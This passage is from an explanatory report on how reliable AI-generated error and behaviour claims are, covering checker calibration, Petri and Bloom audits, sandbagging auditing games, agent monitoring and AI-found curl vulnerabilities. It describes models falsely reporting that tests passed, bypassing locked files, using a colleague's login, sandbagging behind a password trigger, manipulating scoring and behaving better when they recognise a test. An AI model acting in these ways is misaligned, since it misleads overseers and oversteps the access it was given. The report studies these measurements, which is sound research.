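George and Stuhlmüller therefore multiplied all their reported error counts by two-thirds, which lowered the average for GPT-4's summaries from 1.26 errors to 0.84. This correction was sensible, and many later evaluators have skipped it. But George and Stuhlmüller applied the same factor to four different models, and to summaries that the models had revised in response to the flags.

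A single correction factor is unlikely to fit both the original and the revised summaries. Suppose the originals have 100 flags, 66 of them right. If revision removes half of the real errors and all 34 false flags remain, 33 of the 67 flags left are right, or 49%. Multiplying by two-thirds would overstate the number of remaining errors and understate how much the revision helped.

George and Stuhlmüller also say they would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's explanations. The explanations may have pointed them to real mistakes, but may also have made some false flags more convincing. Having contractors without specialist knowledge judge the claims instead did not solve this problem, because the contractors agreed with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims.

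### How to calibrate a checker

Calibrating a checker means measuring how often its verdicts are wrong, so that an evaluator can correct for them. The most direct way is to have people judge a random sample of the claims it accepted and another of the claims it rejected. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 error claims, and people check 100 from each group:

| Checker's verdict | Claims | Real in the sample of 100 | Estimated real claims |
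| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 600 | 80 | 480 |
| Rejected | 400 | 20 | 80 |

About 560 of the 1,000 claims are real, so the veridicality rate is 56%, whereas the checker accepted 60% of the claims. The checker's sensitivity is 480/560, or 86%, and its specificity is 320/440, or 73%. An evaluator can use these two numbers to adjust the checker's acceptance rate on later batches with the Rogan–Gladen correction. An evaluator who checked only the accepted claims would have found the 120 false ones but missed the 80 real ones that the checker rejected.

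The estimate of 56% has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 62%. Without the checker, people would have needed to judge about 300 randomly chosen claims to get an interval this narrow. The checker therefore saves about a third of the human work, and a more accurate one would save more.

As with disputed cases, the people judging should reach their own answer before they see the checker's verdict or reasoning, as the internist did when reviewing accepted statements in the cardiology study. Hiding the verdict doesn't help if the judges are unreliable, and rare mistakes still take many checks to find. If the checker is wrong about 2% of the claims in one group, a sample of 100 will contain about two mistakes, and finding ten would take about 500 checks.

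#### Adding claims known to be false

Claims known to be false can be used to test both AI checkers and human judges. The doctors in the census of medical notes judged findings that the panel had rejected, but nobody knew whether those findings were false. If the sample had also included ten claims known to be false and the doctors had accepted most of them, this would have shown that they were too agreeable. If they had rejected all ten, this would have been reassuring, although the 95% interval for their specificity would still have run from 72% to 100%.

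Lin and colleagues created such claims on a large scale. They took sentences from human reviews of research papers and had an AI model change each one in a specified way, for example by altering a number or inventing a comparison. They then tested checkers on the altered reviews.

Four existing tools for detecting unsupported statements did little better than chance at telling which reviews contained an altered sentence. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was at most 0.03. An AI model that could look up passages in the paper and had seen worked examples reached 0.61 when judging one sentence at a time. A checker that works on other kinds of text may therefore fail on criticisms of a technical paper.

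Lin and colleagues' automatic filter removed altered sentences that still meant the same as the original, but an altered sentence can differ in meaning and still be true of the paper, so someone should confirm that each added claim is false. The claims should also resemble the mistakes that reviewers make, because a checker that rejects an absurd claim may still accept one that cites the right passage but gets a threshold slightly wrong.

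#### Using a different model family

A checker from the same model family as the reviewer may make the same mistakes. In the cardiology study, the checker and the second judge were both OpenAI models, and the second judge repeated almost half of the flags classed as checker errors. Using models from different companies should reduce this overlap, though nobody in that study tested this.

Models from different companies can also apply the same instructions differently. The two models on Fox and colleagues' panel agreed on 86.2% of the suspected errors, but their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.44 because both rejected so many. In a sample of 115 notes, Claude Opus 5 upheld at least one finding in 27.8% of the notes, while GPT-5.5 did so in 54.8%. Running both models reveals this difference but doesn't show which is more accurate.

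A checker from a different model family is still not independent if it reads the first model's conclusions. In *Audit Without Verification*, the auditor was always a different model from the agents, but it still repeated their false alarms. Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement, because it shows people which claims to check. In the cardiology study, accepted statements that the second judge disputed were wrong about twelve times as often as those it did not dispute, although that comparison rests on only 11 disputed statements.

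A calibration applies only to the model, instructions and type of material that the evaluator tested. Fox and colleagues found that thresholds for detecting omissions in medical notes, set on their artificial test notes, did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. An evaluator who changes the model, instructions or type of material needs a new sample of claims checked by people, including some that the checker rejected.

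## Audits of how a model behaves

Claims about a model's conduct, such as that it deceives users, flatters them or pursues a hidden aim, are harder to check than claims about a medical note, which anyone can compare with the recording. Claims about conduct usually describe what the model tends to do, but a transcript shows only what it did once, in one situation.

### How Petri produces a finding

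Many of these audits use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to test. One seed tells the auditor to play a user near the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans.
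2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the model under test, called the *target*. The auditor writes the user's messages and invents the results of any tools the target uses.
3. If the target behaves well, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. The target has no memory of the abandoned branch.
4. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), and cites numbered messages as evidence.
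5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario and how plausible the scenario looked. Meridian Labs advises checking those scores first.

Retrying from an earlier point helps an auditor find rare failures, but it makes a single finding a poor guide to how common the failure is. If a target model misbehaves in 5% of attempts, an auditor who tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

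### Four meanings of "real"

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor is given a seed to test whether the target hides bad news from a busy manager. The auditor plays the manager and asks the target to run 40 tests on a billing program before a board meeting. It then invents a long log in which 38 tests pass and two in the middle time out. The target replies that all 40 tests passed. The judge gives the target 8 out of 10 for deception and writes that the target concealed two failures to please the manager.

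Whether this finding is real depends on which of four questions the evaluator asks:

| Question | Check | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the quoted behaviour occur? | Read the reply and the log, and confirm that the target wrote the reply | Yes |
| Does it recur? | Return to the point just before the reply and let the target answer 20 times | 6 of 20 replies are false |
| Does it fit the label? | Move the two timeouts to the last line of the log and repeat | 0 of 20 replies are false |
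| Would it occur outside the staged scenario? | Read 200 real sessions in which a test timed out | 2 contain a false report |

The judge quoted the target accurately, and the behaviour recurs. But a model that wanted to hide the timeouts would presumably still hide them when they were easy to see. The target more likely overlooked them, so "deception" is the wrong label. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the model sometimes misses a timeout in a long log and reports success. This happens in about 1% of real sessions with a timeout, compared with 30% in the staged scenario.

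An evaluator who asks only the first question would count the judge's finding as real, but one who asks the third would count it as false. The share of behavioural findings counted as real therefore means little unless the evaluator says which questions were used to check each finding.

### Do people agree with the judges?

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), another open-source tool from Anthropic's researchers, measures how often a target model shows one chosen behaviour across many generated scenarios. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at 0.75.

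A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a judge who scored every transcript two points too high could still get a perfect 1. Bloom counts a behaviour as present at a score of 7 or higher, so those two points could greatly change the measured rate. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and the human readers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes these two Claude models made, which probably favoured those models.

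Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closer to measuring a veridicality rate. They studied coding agents that do more than the user asked. An auditor model continued 100 real coding sessions towards each of three situations, with three different targets, for 900 audits in all. They later added 300 audits to test one of the labels. A separate judge looked for the behaviour in each situation, and a person who couldn't see its verdicts checked ten audits per judge:

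| What the judge looked for | Agreement with the person | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a colleague's login details | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Getting around a locked file | 8 of 8, with 2 undecided | 100% |
| Editing files when the user only asked questions | 7 of 10 | 55% |

Lim and Neo weighted the precision figures to represent all the audits. Each figure is based on at most seven flagged transcripts, so true precision could be much lower, even where the measured score is perfect.

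In all three disagreements, the target had edited only comments, documentation or a context file. The person didn't count such edits, but the written definition covered any change to a file, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts and attributed the disagreements to a human misreading. They are right about the definition, but someone who reads that a model "edits files without being asked" will probably imagine changes to working code. By that standard, only about half of the flags were real.

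Neither Anthropic's announcement of Petri nor its *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives a figure for how often Petri's judges agree with people. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured agreement among three judge models scoring Petri transcripts. They describe the agreement as moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.63 to 0.75 across three behaviours (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

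The choice of judge can also change a published rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers from models whose training may have made them misbehave. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

Some judges refuse to score certain transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate the auditor's conduct in 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly those about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. If a judge of the target's behaviour skipped the same material, the measured rate would leave out some of the most dangerous situations.

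### How much a finding depends on the auditor

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times. Scores were stable for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour being tested, but varied widely for those in between. A single alarming transcript from one of those in-between scenarios is weak evidence of how the next run will go.

Repeating an audit with the same auditor can also make a result look more stable than it is. Slater and colleagues changed only the material they gave Petri's auditor. In about 20 audits per condition, they measured reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor just the benchmark's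 abstract produced most of the increase. Giving it a real codebase lowered the score in two pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

The target was the same in each comparison, so a Petri score depends on the auditor as well as the target. Anthropic treats Petri scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values also depend on how many seeds give a model a chance to misbehave.

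### Testing the label

In Lim and Neo's locked-file scenario, the target tries to edit a file and gets a read-only error. The three targets got around the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions. An agent could reasonably take the error for a broken setting that it ought to repair, so getting around the lock may not be defiance, even though it looks like it.

To separate the two explanations, Lim and Neo repeated the same 100 sessions with an explicit project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but the judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 sessions. In one of them, Kimi K3's reasoning acknowledged the rule and included the sentence "I need to work around it." In another, it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put its change elsewhere. The label "ignores explicit restrictions" therefore fairly describes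 some of Kimi K3's behaviour, but this test does not support applying it to the other two models.

Anthropic tested whistleblowing in a similar way. In some Petri audits, models placed in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then replaced the wrongdoing with harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, and the models sometimes tried to report those too. The attempts to report were real, but they are poor evidence that the models were trying to prevent harm. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar story pattern.

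### From the staged scenario to ordinary use

Lim and Neo began with real sessions because auditors often struggle to invent convincing ones. They had a judge compare transcripts with real sessions and choose the more realistic of each pair. The judge chose audits that continued a real session 42% of the time, almost as often as the original sessions (43%), but chose audits that Petri generated from scratch only 29% of the time. The 42% and 43% figures come from only ten original sessions.

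Even a perfectly realistic audit doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in practice. That rate is the share of sessions in which the situation arises, multiplied by the share of those in which the model misbehaves. If one session in a thousand involved a deliberately locked file and the model bypassed the lock 90% of the time, the bypass would occur in about one session in 1,100.

Staging can also hide misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. To make the tests harder to recognise, Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets.

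### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, investigators examine a model without knowing what its makers have trained it to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. That game had no benign models as controls.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish benign models from models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during a test. One team prepared two models that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign models, some with distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

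In the first phase, the investigators flagged four of the five models as sandbagging, but only one of the four was, a veridicality rate of 25%. The other three were benign, and the investigators missed the second sandbagger. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but such training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

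Taylor and colleagues warn that a game this small can't provide reliable rates. The first team had also chosen the distracting habits to cause false alarms, so investigators might do better on ordinary models. Even so, the game shows that experienced people can spend weeks on a model and still reach a confident but false conclusion.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The run succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

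These figures measure recall, so a run can count as successful even if nine of its guesses are wrong. If each successful run had one correct guess, 5.8% of the guesses made with the best tool would have named the planted behaviour. The share of guesses that are true could be higher, because some of the others may describe real quirks of the original model, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

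Some of the agents' wrong guesses came from false or misread evidence. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents that could read summaries of Petri audits tended to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, and succeeded in 30.9% of runs. When a model had been trained to become more and more cheerful during a conversation, the summaries described its rising enthusiasm correctly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

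The answer key may also be unreliable, because a model listed as having a planted behaviour may hardly show it. An investigator who reports nothing unusual about such a model may be right. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore filtered the smaller AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original model, and tested their method on seven of them.

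Bloom distinguished models instructed to behave oddly from ordinary ones for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the model instructed to promote itself.

### What laboratories report about flagged transcripts

Anthropic had an AI model review 1,000 evaluation transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, for sandbagging. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's system card (the developer's safety report), people then read the 20 transcripts the reviewing model flagged and found possible sandbagging in one.

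At most 5% of the flags correctly identified sandbagging. Several other flagged transcripts were still worth reading, including two in which the model decided to cheat and two in which it manipulated the scoring system. In four more, the model noticed a way to cheat and declined to use it. The categories in the summary account for only 19 of the 20 flagged transcripts. These counts don't show how much sandbagging the reviewing model missed in the other 980 transcripts.

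After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic ran a much larger search. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so almost everything the first scan flagged was harmless. These false alarms did little damage because no person had to read them. Missed cases were the bigger concern, since an earlier search had overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident. That incident came to light only when staff were preparing files for an outside evaluator.

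OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them triggered by staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor also caught every case that employees reported separately. The alert count doesn't show how many of the alerts were real problems.

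### The dispute over interpretation

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Words such as "deception" and "self-preservation" imply intent, but most studies record only behaviour. They cite, for example, reports that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task.

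Labels are usually defended on the grounds that people agree with them, but people can agree about a scenario without having the facts to know whether they are right. DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, reported 97.1% agreement with human readers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues later examined its scenarios and found that 18% lacked the facts needed to establish the truth.

They propose three levels of evidence: what a model does, what effects this has, and why it happens. A claim about intentions would need evidence of the third kind, such as an experiment that changes the suspected cause and rules out other explanations. Moving the timeouts within the log in the invented audit was a simple version of such an experiment.

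Auditors reply that a search is meant to find candidates for people to examine. Anthropic calls its first Petri results "very provisional", but says that individual cases of concerning behaviour deserve investigation whatever the average scores. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues present their examples of models secretly changing code or helping users commit fraud as case studies from simulations. Contrived scenarios are also hard to avoid when a failure is rare or too dangerous to wait for. Missing a serious failure can do far more harm than reading a few false alarms.

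The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. They object mainly to describing uncertain results as settled. The auditors' reply is convincing for a list of transcripts that someone will read, but much weaker for a published rate or a ranking of models, because readers then see only the total and can't dismiss the false alarms themselves.

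Human reading may not settle every case either. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list interpreting a transcript among the judgement calls in automated testing. They warn that alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If all the readers make the same error, having them read more transcripts won't correct it.

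### Validating a transcript scanner

The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives practical advice on searching transcripts automatically. A *scanner* is a program, often using an AI model, that looks for a particular signal, such as a refusal or a sign that the model is treating the task as a test. The institute recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing the scanner, and turning the research question into signals that a reader could point to in the text.

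After the first run, people should compare a subset of the scanner's results with the correct answers. As with other AI checkers, the subset should include transcripts in which the scanner found nothing. One person is enough for an objective question, such as whether an agent wrote valid code, but a subjective question, such as whether an answer was harmful, may need several because people may disagree or be biased. In the invented audit, one person could check whether the target reported 40 passes when the log showed 38, but several should decide whether the false report was deception.

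Lim and Neo's check met much of this standard. Their sample included flagged, unflagged and borderline transcripts, and the reader did not see the judges' verdicts. But they used only one reader, and all three disagreements were about whether a change to comments or documentation should count as an unwanted edit. More readers could have shown whether most people would classify such changes the same way.

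## Evidence from security and code review in daily use

AI tools now search for flaws in software that people rely on, and the developers who maintain it have to decide which reports to believe. Their verdicts are valuable evidence because they know the code well and the errors arose naturally. But the reports are not a controlled sample. A researcher may submit only the strongest findings, a project may change its rules partway through the year, and no one knows how many errors the tools missed.

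### Two results for one model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations. Two accounts published the following month give very different impressions of how reliable its findings were.

One example comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that has an estimated 30 billion installations. Someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, meaning bugs that an attacker could exploit. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he and the security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one vulnerability, of low severity. Three findings were false positives that described limits already explained in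 curl's documentation, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability.

The other account is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| | curl | Anthropic's programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims assessed | 5 | 1,752 |
| Which claims | All those the report called confirmed vulnerabilities | Part of the 6,202 that Mythos rated high or critical |
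| Who judged | curl's maintainers | Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic |
| Judged real | 1 (20%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Judged high or critical | 0 | 1,094 (62.4%) |

The first percentage comes from one scan of one unusual program, and the second is a vendor's figure for findings it chose to have assessed, so neither is Mythos's general rate.

### Why the rates differ

Five claims is a small sample, so the 95% Wilson interval for curl's 20% is wide, from 4% to 62%. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. If each claim had a 90.6% chance of being real, a list of five would contain at most one real claim about once in 2,800 times. This calculation assumes the claims are independent, but the three false positives all reported a documented limit as a flaw. If they count as a single mistake, the probability rises to about one in 40.

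The definition of "real" probably matters more. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the firms reproduce each problem and assess whether it is a real bug. A finding counts as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the attacks their project tries to prevent. By that standard, curl's ordinary bug would probably count as valid, and the three documented limits might too.

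A later batch of reports shows how large this effect can be. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

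The veridicality rate is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem does. The higher figure is almost the same as the share that Anthropic's security firms accepted, which suggests that curl's maintainers and the firms might disagree much less about whether a problem exists than about how to classify it. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the scanner may use a different model and rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity.

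The Mythos report shows the same pattern. Besides the five claimed vulnerabilities, it described about twenty bugs that it did not present as security problems, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. The share of true claims in the whole report would therefore be far above 20%.

The judges also had different knowledge and incentives. A security firm can show that a program crashes when used a certain way, but the maintainers know whether anyone would use it that way. The maintainers also have a reason to be strict about what counts as a vulnerability, since each one they confirm requires a patch and a public advisory. Their verdicts can be close: one Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug.

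Giving the model the project's own rules might prevent some of these disagreements. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes tying each scan to a threat model, a written account of the attacks a project tries to prevent. The scans used a later model, Mythos 5, and the foundation reports few false positives. The foundation took part in Anthropic's programme, so this is not an independent test.

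Heavy testing could also have lowered curl's rate. Suppose a scanner makes three false claims about every project. If it also finds 30 real flaws in a little-tested project, 91% of its claims are real. If it finds two in a well-tested project, only 40% of its claims are real. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months.

But by May 26, less than three weeks after the Mythos report arrived, curl's maintainers had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release. Many were probably in the code that Mythos had scanned. Earlier testing may have removed the flaws easiest to find, but Mythos seems to have missed some that people and other tools could find.

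Finally, the assessed claims may not represent the rest. Anthropic had outside firms or its own staff assess 28% of the findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and scaled up the results to estimate nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of that severity. The estimate is sound only if the other 4,450 findings are valid about as often. Without that assumption, the valid share of all 6,202 findings could be anywhere from 26% to 97%. The extremes are implausible, but the unassessed findings could be valid moderately less often if the firms received the best-documented ones first.

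### Anthropic's later figures

By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and accepted 6,009, or 94.2%. In May the share was 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The later total covers other Claude models too, and the mix of projects may have changed, so the increase doesn't show that Mythos improved.

The firms had reviewed only about one in six of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside firm's check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The 94.2% therefore doesn't describe most of the reports that maintainers received.

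The severity ratings are easier to question. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), working for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers' share might be lower across all reported findings, because they usually give their rating in a published advisory and may not write one for a minor problem.

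Garrity also doubts the share of valid findings, because the ledger showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That argument is weaker. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry can be withdrawn because it was wrong, repeated a known issue, or got a new entry after an edit. A low number of fixes doesn't show that findings are false either, since patches take time.

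Duplicates are a more serious problem for the totals. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

### How curl's reports have changed

Stenberg first complained publicly about AI-written reports in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. At the time, curl paid rewards for genuine vulnerabilities. Some people had always submitted weak reports hoping for easy money, but these reports had never been a big problem. AI then made it easy to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist.

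Stenberg has given confirmation rates at several points since:

| Period | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

The 2025 figures come from Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), which also estimates that about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", meaning reports that an AI had obviously written and that described no real problem. The 2024 and spring 2026 rates come from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), where Stenberg says the confirmation rate had risen above its earlier level.

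Report quality has improved since 2025. By October 2026, Stenberg described made-up reports as practically gone, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. The confirmation rate misses some of the improvement because it excludes reports of ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, these made up about 43% of reports. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports identified a real problem.

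It's harder to say why the reports improved. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne, its previous platform, on March 1, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). The better reports began arriving that month. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were submitting nonsense for money.

Better AI models probably contributed too. Developers from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules at the same time. Stenberg calls this poll unscientific, and developers with the most reports to complain about may have been more likely to answer.

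The 11% in the last row is weak evidence of a decline, because it describes a single source and the maintainers had recently begun to reject more minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg mentions a similar result from June, when an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The review listed 22 issues of varying severity, and the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

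A set of reports with a low confirmation rate can also include a very important find. In September, an Anthropic employee used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and the maintainers shortened the release cycle by two weeks to deliver the fix. A veridicality rate counts that flaw the same as one that hardly anyone could trigger.

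### The work of checking

In mid-2025, three or four people worked on each report to curl, usually for at least half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. Each report therefore took 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Two reports a week would take 3 to 24 hours, and seven would take 10.5 to 84.

By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). If 15% of them were vulnerabilities, about six a week were not, compared with about two a week a year earlier. The maintainers therefore had about three times as many reports to reject or reclassify, even though the share of real vulnerabilities had tripled.

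A reviewer that made no false claims could still overwhelm a small team, because real vulnerabilities take even more work. Someone has to verify the problem, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared and explain it in an advisory. By mid-November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed that year, as many as curl's reward programme had produced from 2019 to July 2025.

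AI has made some of the checking easier. Many reports now include a program that reproduces the problem, which used to take a researcher considerable effort to write. But the reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Many also describe combinations of options that no one is likely to use, so reproducing the failure doesn't show that it matters.

In October, curl's main maintainers were overloaded, so the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public to let more people help. Stenberg expects this to spread the work but not to reduce how much each report takes. The maintainers had asked to join the OSS Scanner programme, but Stenberg now thinks it reasonable to reconsider if the findings remain so trivial. Other projects are under similar pressure, and Anthropic says that some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

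### When developers act on a comment

In ordinary code review, nobody has time to judge every comment an AI makes. Companies can instead record the *acceptance rate*, the share of comments that developers accept or act on. This takes little effort, but a developer can act on a false comment or ignore a true one.

The November reports to curl show both problems. About two weeks after the 45 reports arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems they described remained unaddressed. If the maintainers had dealt with the other 30 and changed nothing in response to the four bad reports, the acceptance rate was 30 of 45, or 67%. That understates the share of reports that described a real problem (91%) and greatly overstates the share that described a vulnerability (11%).

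The completely wrong report shows how a false claim could count as a success. It described the situation backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A less careful developer might have applied the patch, and the log would have recorded the comment as accepted.

In Anthropic's programme, by contrast, the patch rate understates the share of reports that were true. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%, although outside firms had accepted 94.2% of the reports they reviewed. Some maintainers had only recently received the reports, and others had no time to work on them.

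Logs may not even show whether a person made the decision. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied proposed code changes on GitHub, including those written by AI agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted agent-written changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for human-written changes.

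Agarwal and colleagues also found that a reasonable change in definitions could reverse a result. In 40.1% of agent-written changes, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones; otherwise they receive less. The study doesn't measure how often developers accept an AI reviewer's comments, but an acceptance rate taken from the same kind of logs would also depend on definitions. For instance, if an agent applies every suggestion automatically, acceptance is little evidence that anyone found a comment convincing.

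A developer who decides which comments to act on is in effect an imperfect checker, so the Rogan–Gladen correction applies. The sensitivity is the share t of true comments that developers act on, and 1 minus the specificity is the share f of false comments that they act on.

The 52.7% acceptance rate for OpenAI's code reviewer is the vendor's own figure. Nobody has published t or f for it, and different assumptions give very different results:

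| Assumed behaviour of developers | t | f | Share of comments that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply most suggestions without much checking | 95% | 30% | 35% |
| Check fairly carefully | 80% | 10% | 61% |
| Skip many true but minor comments | 60% | 5% | 87% |

A reviewer with a 52.7% acceptance rate could therefore be usually right or usually wrong. To find out which, a company would need someone else to check samples of both the accepted and the ignored comments.

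Acceptance rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a tool within the same team, if the developers behave the same way with both. Even then, a version with more persuasive comments could have a higher acceptance rate without being correct more often.
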